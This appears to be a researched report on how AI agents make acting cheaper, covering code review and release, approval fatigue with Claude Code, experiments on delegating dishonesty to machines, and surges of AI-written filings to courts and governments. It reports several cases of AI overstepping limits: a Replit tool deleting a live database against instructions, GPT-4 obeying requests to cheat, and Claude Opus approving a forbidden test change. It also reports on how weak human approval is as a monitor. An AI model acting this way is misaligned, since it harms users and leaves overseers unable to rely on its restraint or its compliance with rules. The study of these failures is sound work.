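Automatic tests are the easiest form of checking to scale up, since a computer can run them on every change, but somebody has to act on the results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check went with about 15% lower odds that a project would merge an agent's pull request. At that rate, a project that merges 75% of pull requests with no failed checks (odds of 3 to 1) would still merge about 65% of those with three (odds of about 1.8 to 1). Some of those failures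 may be false alarms, as many were at OANDA, but OANDA's loss shows the danger of getting used to false alarms.

Agents also write many of the tests. *Between the Commits* (2026) traced how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one entire program. In 15 of 105 steps, Claude made an error that it corrected before saving the work. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three, Claude had changed the program correctly but had not updated the tests to match. There is no comparable figure for people, whose early mistakes usually leave no record.

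The process caught those errors. It would be worse if an agent misunderstood what the customer wants and built the same mistake into both the program and its test, because the test would then pass. A second person reading the test might notice, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewers save time by skipping changes they think are low-risk, which is sensible for any one change, but over many changes it leaves them relying on tests that nobody has read.

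### Whether reviewers are keeping up

Reviewers have kept up surprisingly well. *3100 Opinions* reports that more than half of agents' pull requests at first went in without any visible review, but by February 2026 the figure had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's. That was before the sixfold rise between March and September, however, and the study doesn't distinguish careful reviews from quick glances. According to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), it is unlikely that all AI-written code gets a thorough human review at the present volume.

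Reviewing an agent's work thoroughly can take a lot of effort. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) followed AI-written C++ code changes from review into service. Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the change as they did for human-written changes, and the AI-written changes needed more rounds of automatic building and testing. If review time rises in proportion to objections, a team that adds 100 agent changes to its usual 100 human ones will have nearly three times as much reviewing to do.

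Once these changes were in service, however, engineers reversed them less often than changes written by people. This is the best evidence that frequent AI-written changes can be safe, at least where reviewers are strict. It doesn't show that the code is better in every way. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that reversals are an imperfect sign of faults, because engineers also reverse changes when they redesign something. Popescu and colleagues found that programmers later rewrote more of agents' code than of people's. Their sample dates from the summer of 2025, and the agents have improved greatly since then.

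Software can also do some of the reviewing. The studies in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that automatic reviewers checked agents' pull requests more often than people's. Automatic review may be the only way to check hundreds of millions of changes a month, but it would work less well if the reviewing model tended to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

### What frequent release depends on

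Even a well-tested change can fail, so companies release it gradually. They might start with 1% of customers and extend it only if they see no problems. They can still do this when AI writes the code, but a trial can miss some faults. *WhatsCode* (2025), an account of AI-written code at WhatsApp, reports that such code can pass basic checks and then fail only under particular conditions. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000 and the company has a million customers, a 1% trial will on average reach one affected customer, who may not complain.

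Gradual release also takes time. If each change spends an hour with the first 1% of customers and the company releases five changes an hour, about five are on trial at once. At 50 an hour, about 50 are on trial at once, and engineers who see a fault have to search through them for the one that caused it, as they would after a big release containing many changes.

The next safeguard is the ability to undo a release. Gorven (2016), in *Continuous Deployment to Millions of Users 40 Times a Day*, lists a quick way back to the old version among Facebook's requirements, along with good monitoring and a means of stopping the automation. Code is easy to restore because the old version still exists, but restoring it won't bring back deleted data unless someone has kept a copy. *Coding With AI* (2025) recounts how in July 2025 an AI tool from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user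 had told it not to touch anything. OANDA released its trading software with confidence, but Savor and colleagues describe the way it changed the structure of its databases as "ad hoc and full of fear".

At Facebook and OANDA, the programmer who released a change was also on call if it broke. She had reason to be careful because she might have to get up in the night to fix it, and she could fix it quickly because she had just written it. The companies did not punish reasonable mistakes, so the burden was mostly inconvenience, but it fell on the person who chose to release the change. An agent isn't inconvenienced when its change breaks, and the person who approved the change may never have understood it, particularly if she approves most of what the agent proposes.

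In open-source projects, which anyone can contribute to, the person who submits a change may never return. The maintainers who run the project then have to look after that change, often unpaid, and some also receive large numbers of AI-written bug reports. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) acknowledges the strain on maintainers and describes a new setting that limits how many pull requests some contributors can have open at once. The limit restores a little of the friction that agents removed from submitting changes.

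If AI made faults twice as likely and each took twice as long to fix, the company in the earlier example could make only three times as many changes, instead of twelve, without spending more total time fixing faults. Nobody has measured either effect for AI-written code in general. The number of agent-started pull requests rose sixfold in six months, so a threefold increase in changes could come quickly.

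### Why the argument doesn't carry over to strikes and accusations

A missile strike can't be reversed the way a software release can. Military planners can attack one building instead of ten, but if they have identified the wrong building, the people in it are dead. Planners may also not learn of the mistake for months, if ever, because the attacker rarely controls the ground afterwards. More frequent strikes therefore allow little of the quick correction that makes frequent software releases safer.

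Debt notices and fraud findings are easier to withdraw, and a government could send them gradually. Michigan could have had staff check its computer's first 20 fraud findings. At an error rate of 93%, they would almost certainly have noticed a serious problem, and 20 families would have suffered instead of tens of thousands. Australia ran pilots before Robodebt, but a pilot helps only if officials look for the right kind of failure. A website that stops working sets off alarms, but when someone who owed nothing failed to answer a Robodebt notice, the department just recorded a debt.

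The officials who sent those notices were not on call either. A programmer at Facebook could undo her own mistake within hours, but the recipients of the notices had to get mistakes corrected themselves, and even one who eventually cleared her name had spent months worrying. Restoring a wrongly removed web page is also slow, because copyright law imposes a waiting period.

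## Handing the act to a machine: do people hold back less?

A programmer who approves an AI agent's change without reading it saves effort, but she may not notice what she is agreeing to, or she may notice but feel that the agent is responsible rather than her. A reminder may solve the first problem but not the second. A driver who has stopped noticing a toll needs only a reminder of the price, but someone who tells a machine to lie for her already knows what it will do, so a reminder would add nothing.

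Inattention and passing responsibility to a machine both affect the cost of acting in the threshold model. Inattention makes that cost seem smaller without changing it. Passing responsibility to a machine removes part of it, the discomfort of having done the thing personally.

### Tolls that drivers stop noticing

At a cash booth, a driver has to stop and hand over the money. Electronic systems such as E-ZPass in the American Northeast deduct the toll as the car passes. In *E-ZTAX* (2009), Amy Finkelstein estimates that tolls on roads that adopted such systems eventually became 20 to 40% higher than they would have been otherwise.

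Drivers who paid tolls electronically were much less aware of what they paid. Finkelstein's online appendix describes one survey, at an antiques show in Massachusetts in 2007, in which she asked people who had driven there on the state turnpike about the toll they had paid that day.

Two other findings suggest that tolls rose because drivers noticed them less. Under electronic collection, a higher toll discouraged fewer drivers, and the timing of toll changes depended less on elections. Drivers' willingness to pay more for a shorter wait might also have led authorities to raise tolls, but it wouldn't explain why elections mattered less, since voters who noticed an increase could still resent it.

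Toll authorities clearly acted more freely, because raising a toll now brought them less blame. It is less certain whether drivers made more trips, since they noticed the tolls less but also paid more. NBER's *Hidden Taxes Are Easier to Raise* places the study in an older debate about the effort of paying taxes. Economists have estimated that people spend about ten cents' worth of time on record keeping and filing for each dollar of tax, and many have suspected that this nuisance helps keep taxes down.

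### Electricity bills that nobody opens

Automatic payment can have a similar effect on people who decide for themselves how much to use. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, reasoned that customers who no longer look at their electricity bills lose track of the price and behave as if it had fallen. According to ECD Online's *Consumers use more energy if they don't see the bill*, he tested this with 1994–2010 billing records from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina.

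Households that paid their bills automatically used 4 to 6% more electricity than those that didn't, and businesses used 8% more, according to a Duke University press release that Shannon (2015) reposted as *Consumption rises with automated bill payment*. If a household's price elasticity were 0.25, the price would normally have to fall by nearly a fifth for the household to use 5% more.

Customers chose whether to pay automatically, which weakens the comparison. The records begin about eleven years before automatic payment did, so it is possible to compare the same household before and after it signed up. But its circumstances may have changed at the same time. A couple with a new baby, for example, might want both fewer chores and a warmer house.

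Low-income customers who spread their payments evenly over the year used 7% more electricity. They could still read their bills, but the amount due no longer rose in the months when they used more. A bill therefore discourages waste only if it shows the cost of recent use. Sexton told Duke Today (2015) that making prices more noticeable could reduce demand more cheaply than many existing programmes.

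### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested responsibility with a task in which people knew exactly how much they could gain by lying. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Hundreds of studies have used this kind of task, and people who cheat in it are also more likely to do things like dodge fares.

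The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting every 1 as a 6. Others trained it by choosing a set of example reports, in which the reports were all honest, sometimes too high or always 6. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

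| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Program following their rules | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples they chose | About 50% |
| Program with a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the program to lie, as someone writing a rule does. Köbis and colleagues think this deniability made cheating more comfortable. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and the shares who were honest were very similar.

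The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone who left it near the middle without much thought counted as cheating. But changing the dial's labels made little difference. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also reports that between a third and a half of the people who set a goal cheated as much as they could, which a careless choice of the middle can't explain.

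Deniability also can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. Lying once in advance may be easier than lying repeatedly with the true number on the screen.

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Larger sums would tempt more people, but serious fraud also has victims and can lead to prison. So the order of the four methods is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the exact percentages.

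The experiment also exposes a gap in the substitution view. The program replaced honest reports with dishonest ones, but counting acts would miss that change because everyone made ten reports, whichever method they used.

### Who obeys a dishonest instruction

People usually instruct current AI models in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die task, for both a human agent and a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. One participant, quoted in Scientific American, told the agent to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

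The bigger difference was in how the agents responded. The researchers recruited 975 people as agents, paid them a bonus for following instructions, and gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4. They then repeated the exercise with a tax game, in which people had to declare their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Human agents and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time.

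| Requests for full cheating that agents obeyed | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

About 14 in every 100 people asked the machine to cheat fully at dice. Human agents given those 14 requests would carry out about six, while GPT-4 would carry out 13. The same number of requests leads to more than twice as much cheating because there are no human agents who might refuse. Robodebt removed a similar safeguard by ending officers' checks of each file.

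In the tax game, people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human agent to declare 85%. The difference is small, but it could cost a government a lot if it held for a whole country.

GPT-4 is now an old model. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that the leading models pass at least 93% of tests of whether they resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resist the pressure in 75% of tests. These tests differ from lying about dice, so the results don't show how much obedience to dishonest requests has fallen.

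A model may also refuse to take part in a serious crime but agree to a minor deception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, obeyed 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. But in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), it refused every illegal instruction from a chief executive in an invented scenario. Some other models in that study always or almost always obeyed.

Someone who wants an agent to act dishonestly can therefore look for a more obedient one. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

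An agent can still add restraint by refusing. A person who fills in her own tax return can leave out some income without anyone objecting. If her agent refuses to leave it out, she has to enter the false figure herself, and the dice experiment suggests many people are less willing to do that.

### Giving a machine the difficult choice

People may also hand over a moral decision they have nothing to gain from. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between two charitable donations, one paying for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin supplements for seven. They could also leave the choice to a delegate, and their own pay was the same either way.

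In the first study, 17% of participants delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 6.75% when it was another participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to a person. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, people delegated more often to an AI but less often to a person.

People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if the delegate was an AI. But some of them may have cared less about the decision from the start. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people talked themselves into trusting the AI, but such a small difference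 is only weak evidence of that.

The experiment shows that some people prefer to avoid a hard choice, but not that they act more often. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, comes closer to testing restraint. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT if they were willing to wait much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave away significantly less. More generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the lower giving doesn't seem to be explained by selfish people choosing to use it.

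*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where group members contribute to a shared fund and risk losing their remaining money if the fund falls short. This is possibly because people who instruct an agent in advance can't later withhold money out of annoyance with the others. Deciding in advance might therefore weaken restraint in the dice task, where seeing the true number reminds people to be honest, but strengthen it when the temptation comes later.

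These experiments at least separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of danger, which is harder to do with weapons. The officers who were more willing to launch a drone than a piloted bomber may have felt less responsible for the drone, but the drone also put no crew at risk.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Approval prompts are meant to keep a person attentive and responsible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show its user each command and wait for permission to run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

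A high approval rate may mean only that the agent proposes sensible commands. Suppose it proposes 1,000 commands, 30 of which are bad. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 and a bored user who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the bored user stops only about one bad command on average.

More generally, if p is the share of commands that are bad, d the share of bad commands that the user catches, and f the share of good commands that she rejects by mistake, the approval rate is

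1 − pd − (1 − p)f.

Safety depends on d, which can't be calculated from the approval rate alone. The direct way to measure d is to plant commands known to be bad and count how many of them people reject.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

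These results point strongly to inattention. Most of the commands that users ordinarily reject are probably harmless ones they didn't want. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and rejected nothing else, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers protecting their own files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so a low score for human reviewers supported its case. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may come from differences between testers, since those who click through prompts faster reach the fiftieth sooner.

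A better test would plant the commands, with safeguards to stop them from running, at random points in people's real work. It would also include unusual but harmless commands, because otherwise someone who rejects everything unfamiliar would look attentive.

People seem to use more judgement when Claude presents a whole plan than when it proposes a single command, since they reject 39% of plans. Some of those rejections may only be requests for changes. But plans come up less often than commands, and people can more easily see how a plan differs from what they wanted.

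### How approval changes with experience

Users also become more willing to let an agent act without asking for approval. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

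Anthropic sees this as a gradual build-up of trust, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic adds that users had to approve every action by default, so some may only have been changing the settings to suit a preference they already had. People who disliked working with the agent were also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. These rates don't show which group paid more attention. Experienced users may have supervised Claude more closely once they stopped approving each step, but new users had less need to interrupt because they could refuse permission instead.

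Anthropic reported in August that 62% of users had turned off Claude Code's permission checks at some point or told it to stop prompting them about certain kinds of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Prompting people too often may therefore lead them to remove the safeguard altogether.

*To cheat or not to cheat?*, a survey of undergraduates, found that a sense of control over AI was not associated with greater honesty. Students who critically evaluated its output relied on it less and were somewhat less dishonest. The survey can't show which of these came first, but it is a reason to doubt that an approval button protects anyone merely by making the user feel in charge.

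Replacing the human reviewer with an AI model would avoid boredom, but models can also approve too readily. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Claude Opus was responsible for a project's tests, and its instructions forbade any change to them. A teammate who wanted to finish on time switched off a faulty test and asked Opus to approve the change, which it did three times. Opus always refused when switching off a check could hurt someone.

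An agent can also get the user to pay more attention by asking questions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Claude paused to ask for guidance on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it. An occasional question about a real uncertainty is more likely to get a considered answer than one of many requests to run a routine command. But a question will make the user hold back only if it concerns whether to act at all. For example, asking her which customers should receive a letter gives her no reason to reconsider sending it.

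## AI agents: more claims, applications and attacks, and how receivers respond

An agent can do most of the work of sending a letter before it asks its user which customers should receive it. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, writing and negotiating take little effort across whole markets. Agents will do some work that people already do, such as an estate agent's, but they think the larger effect may come from things people would never have attempted, because agents lower the threshold of what is "worth doing". An agent can also keep trying after repeated failures with little extra effort. For example, it could start haggling in January over a holiday rental for the summer of the following year.

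The landlord then has to answer, or get an agent of his own. When requests become easy to send but not to read, the people who receive them run out of time. Economists call this congestion, and it can hurt the senders too.

### How cheap applications can leave everyone worse off

Suppose 100 freelancers compete for work from ten clients. Each client has one contract to offer and time to read 20 applications. Every freelancer is well suited to two of the clients. A contract brings her a profit of $720, and an application takes an hour of her time, which she values at $20.

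When 20 well-suited freelancers apply to each client, each application has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so it is worth $36 on average. If a freelancer applies to a client who suits her less well, her chance is about half that, and the application is worth $18, which is less than it costs. Each freelancer therefore applies to two clients, and every client reads 20 good applications.

An agent now cuts the cost of an application to $5. The first freelancer to use one applies to all ten clients and roughly triples her chance of work. When the others copy her, each client receives 100 applications and reads 20 at random. On average, only four of those 20 come from well-suited people.

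| Result per freelancer | Average profit from contracts | Cost of applying | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone applies by hand to two clients | $72 | $40 | $32 |
| One freelancer uses an agent to apply to all ten | About $216 for her | $50 | About $166 |
| Everyone uses an agent to apply to all ten | $72 | $50 | $22 |
| Everyone uses an agent but applies to only two | $72 | $10 | $62 |

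The freelancers end up with $22 each instead of $32, even though applying costs a quarter of what it did. The clients are also worse off, because they choose from fewer suitable people. If one freelancer alone went back to two applications, her chance of work would fall from 10% to about 3%, and she would keep about $14. Everyone would prefer the outcome in the last row, but they need a rule to reach it.

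Shahidi and colleagues use job applications as an example of congestion, though they don't measure how far applications have risen. They also cite research in which algorithmic help with application essays significantly raised people's chances of being hired. Both can be true, because help that gives one applicant an advantage may give her none once her rivals have it too. A carefully written letter also used to be a sign that the applicant really wanted the job, but it is a much weaker sign when it takes no effort to write.

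### Stories, papers and bug reports

In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting submissions because it was receiving five times its usual number, many of them written by AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, quote its editor, Neil Clarke: "we can't hear the people we're trying to listen to." Closing protected the editors from the extra submissions, but it also shut out writers who had spent months on a story.

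Scientific journals and conferences face a slower version of the problem. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records on the subject. Several studies link researchers' use of AI to more papers, more submissions and greater pressure on reviewers. These studies are observational, and the researchers who took up AI first may already have planned to publish more.

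Rewards for bug reports can encourage people to send reports that are probably wrong. Suppose a company pays $500 for each genuine fault found in its software, and one in 100 of an agent's reports is right. Each report is then worth $5 on average to the sender, which doesn't justify an hour of a person's time but easily justifies a dollar's worth of computing. The company's staff must read 99 wrong reports for each correct one.

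### Eighty-four surges in requests to governments

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for government services that were struggling with AI-assisted requests. An AI model first listed 2,288 services that might be affected, in 13 areas such as tax, housing and justice. Further AI searches gathered evidence on these services, and a person reviewed the results. Only 84 cases, from 11 of the countries, met all three of the study's conditions.

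Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make the request easier, evidence that requests had become more numerous or more complex, and a public statement from the government body or another reputable source attributing the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 cases. In the other 26, it came only from outside sources such as newspapers or professional journals.

In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the procedure themselves. The surges so far therefore come from AI making writing easier, and agents that complete a whole application alone could add to them. The number of requests rose in only 50 cases. In the other 34, people sent longer or more elaborate requests, but not evidently more of them. Either change can overwhelm an office, but only the 50 cases are relevant to whether people act more often.

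Schmitz and colleagues don't estimate how many requests AI caused. They looked only for services with a surge, so they can't say how common surges are. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI, so their judgements may not be independent. And an official who recognises an AI-written letter can't tell whether its sender would have written without AI.

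### Americans who sue without a lawyer

For two decades, about 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, had at least one party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025.

Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while defendants without lawyers became slightly less common. The rise was steep in civil rights and consumer credit cases, where writing the complaint is much of the early work. There was almost none in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before 2023, so a change in one court's rules can't explain the rise.

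Some of these plaintiffs may have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot, which would be substitution. Figures in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) put a rough upper limit on this. In 89 districts, cases without a lawyer rose by 62%, or about 15,800, between 2019 and 2025, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3%, or about 6,300. Even if all 6,300 had become cases without a lawyer, they would explain only 40% of the rise. This assumes that the number of cases with lawyers would otherwise have stayed level. If it would have grown, substitution could explain a larger share.

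Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy gave too little weight to other causes, such as growing household debt. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would increase the number of defendants without lawyers, and that number fell. The last recession doesn't seem to have had such an effect either, since the share in the 89 districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022.

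Georgetown Law's other explanation is more plausible. In 2025 the federal government dropped many consumer-protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which left people to sue for themselves. More than half of the increase since the earlier average came in that fiscal year. These changes can't explain the growth in 2024, but they may have added a good deal to the growth that followed.

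Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing, but the older complaints serve as a test and produced almost no false alarms. The detector may still miss reworded AI text. Lawyers probably wrote most of the sample, because the archive contains relatively few complaints by people without a lawyer.

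*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers only plaintiffs without lawyers in civil rights and some other statutory cases. Excluding complaints on standard forms, about 14% of those filed since generative AI arrived appeared to be AI-drafted. Shah and Levy's counts imply that about 31% of all cases without a lawyer in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 were in excess of the old average. The two figures cover different cases, but the gap suggests that detectors miss many AI-drafted complaints, that people also use AI for advice and then write the complaint themselves, or that AI explains only part of the increase.

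In the threshold model, cheaper filing should bring in cases worth less to the people who file them. The added cases don't seem to have been much weaker legally.

| Cases with a party who has no lawyer | Before generative AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the court's record per case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |

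The last three rows cover only cases that ended within 180 days, and slower cases may turn out differently. Outright wins remained below 1%. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Levy as saying that it is therefore unclear whether people are getting more justice. The number of settlements reached within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, which is a better sign for the plaintiffs. But a defendant may settle a bad claim because fighting it would cost more.

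Each case also takes up more of the court's time. More cases and more activity in each one raised record entries per court by 158%. Lawyers contributed too, with entries per case rising from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where every party had a lawyer. Georgetown Law objects to describing the increase as a burden that poor people place on courts, and points out that companies use AI for bulk debt claims.

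### German benefit claimants

German social courts hear disputes over benefits and social insurance. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI, and have received letters of more than 4,000 pages.

Disputes with Jobcenters, the offices that pay basic income support, also rose nationally. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, compares the first seven months of 2025 and 2026. Objections sent to the offices rose by 31%, lawsuits by about 19%, and requests for urgent rulings, which a court can issue before it hears the full case, by 125%.

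The difference between lawsuits and urgent requests has more than one possible explanation. Someone who has two days to write to a court may benefit most from a program that does it in minutes. But people also seek urgent rulings when they can't pay the rent, and according to the study behind Sell's figures, growing financial pressure on poor households is a possible cause. A charity that helps claimants says Jobcenters have become harsher. Either change would give people more reason to go to court, even if writing the letter took as long as before.

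Urgent cases at the Sozialgericht Duisburg jumped, especially in the second half of 2025, and the court's president thinks AI was largely responsible (*Pressebericht 2025*, 2026). The federal government told the Bundestag that it had no concrete findings of an increase in AI-written filings in other kinds of court. That is weak evidence against a general surge, because the government may not have counted such filings.

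Longer records are another reason to be cautious about attributing increases to AI. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that social court lawsuits in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, rose by 9% in 2025 after falling for six years. The 2025 total was still 26% below that of 2018, when lawsuits rose by 15% without any contribution from chatbots.

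Many of the complaints about Jobcenters are justified. In 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits and between a quarter and a third of objections led the office to correct its decision at least in part. Half of the successful objections succeeded because of the office's own errors. In Saxony, claimants' success rate in lawsuits decided by a court fell from 23.35% in 2024 to 21.22% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. More weak claims could explain this drop, but the rate had also fallen between 2022, when it was 26.34%, and 2024.

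### Attacks on computers

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

Familiar attacks can still reach new victims. Suppose an attack takes a day's work, which the attacker values at £300, and succeeds once in 50 attempts. Only a target that would yield more than £15,000 is worth attacking. If an agent cuts the cost to £3, that threshold falls to £150, and small businesses such as a village garage become worth attacking too. An agent can also repeat a failed attempt hundreds of times for almost nothing.

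The garage can make attacks fail more often, though it can't charge attackers a fee or ask them for identification. If better security cut the success rate from one in 50 to one in 5,000, a target would again have to yield £15,000 to be worth attacking. Such a cut may be achievable, since the Centre said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. But the garage has to pay for better security even if nobody ever attacks it.

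### What receivers can do

People who receive lawful requests have more choices. They can make requests harder to send or less rewarding, or they can handle more of them.

| Response | Effect on the number of requests | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Falls, mainly among requests worth little to the sender | People short of money |
| Limit per person | Falls among heavy senders only | People with many genuine requests, and charities that file for others |
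| Identity check | Falls where one sender poses as many | People without the right documents or devices |
| Step in person | Falls for everyone, because an agent can't attend | People who are ill, live far away or can't leave work |
| Penalty for false claims | Falls among senders who expect to be caught | Honest people who are unsure of their case |
| More staff | May rise, because quicker answers make asking more worthwhile | Nobody |
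| AI on the receiving side | May rise for the same reason | People whose requests the software wrongly rejects |

Governments responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Nobody has yet measured how well most of these responses worked.

An office that already takes payments can introduce a fee quickly. Australia has considered bringing back a fee for freedom-of-information requests, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports plans for a fee in the German social courts. American federal courts already charge $405 to file a case, which probably deterred some people, but the number of plaintiffs without lawyers still nearly doubled. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

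In the freelancers' example, a fee of $15 per application would bring the cost back to $20, and everyone would again apply to two clients. A limit of two applications each would have the same effect without charging anyone. Per-person limits work less well when the increase comes from many people who each send one request. Shah and Levy's early analysis suggests that only a small part of the American increase comes from existing litigants filing more often, so a limit on cases per person would barely reduce it. A page limit might help more with very long filings, such as the 4,000-page letter sent to a German judge.

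Limiting how much each person can submit requires identifying each person. During a public consultation on energy policy, Japanese authorities blocked submissions by internet address, which can shut out everyone who shares a connection. A digital identity is more precise, and more than 100 jurisdictions have some system for one, but it won't stop someone from logging in and then letting an agent take over. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity, yet its courts are still among the 84 cases because AI had made the filings more complex.

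Requiring people to appear in person would stop an agent from handling the whole process, but it would also restore the burden for those who had the most trouble with it. The closures of American disability offices showed that even modest inconvenience can turn away people with good claims. The NRV (2026), a German judges' association, instead suggests an easy online route into the social courts that guides people through their claim. If that led claimants to supply the relevant facts in a fixed order, judges would have less to read, though the easier route might also bring in more claims.

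Penalties can separate good claims from bad ones better than a flat fee. In the bug-report example, a sender who is right once in 100 times gains $4 per report after paying for computing. A $10 deposit, returned only if the report was correct, would cost that sender $9.90 per report on average, making the reports unprofitable. A careful researcher who was right nine times in ten would forfeit an average of $1 per report. But the same deposit on benefit claims would be unfair, because an honest claimant may lose on a point of law she could not have known. Fining everyone who lost in a German social court would penalize about two thirds of the people who sued.

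A gentler approach is to reduce the reward for intermediaries. In the Netherlands, firms had been filing objections to property valuations on behalf of owners. A change in the law stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, but owners could still object.

Hiring more staff would avoid shutting anyone out. Some German courts have kept up so far. The court in Duisburg cut the average length of its cases from 14.8 months to 13.65 in 2025, despite the jump in urgent requests. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) reports about 11.6% more completed cases than the year before, and urgent rulings took hardly any longer. But across North Rhine-Westphalia, the courts completed 5% fewer lawsuits in 2025 while receiving 9% more, and the backlog grew by about 3,500. American federal courts can't hire more judges on their own, because Congress sets the number.

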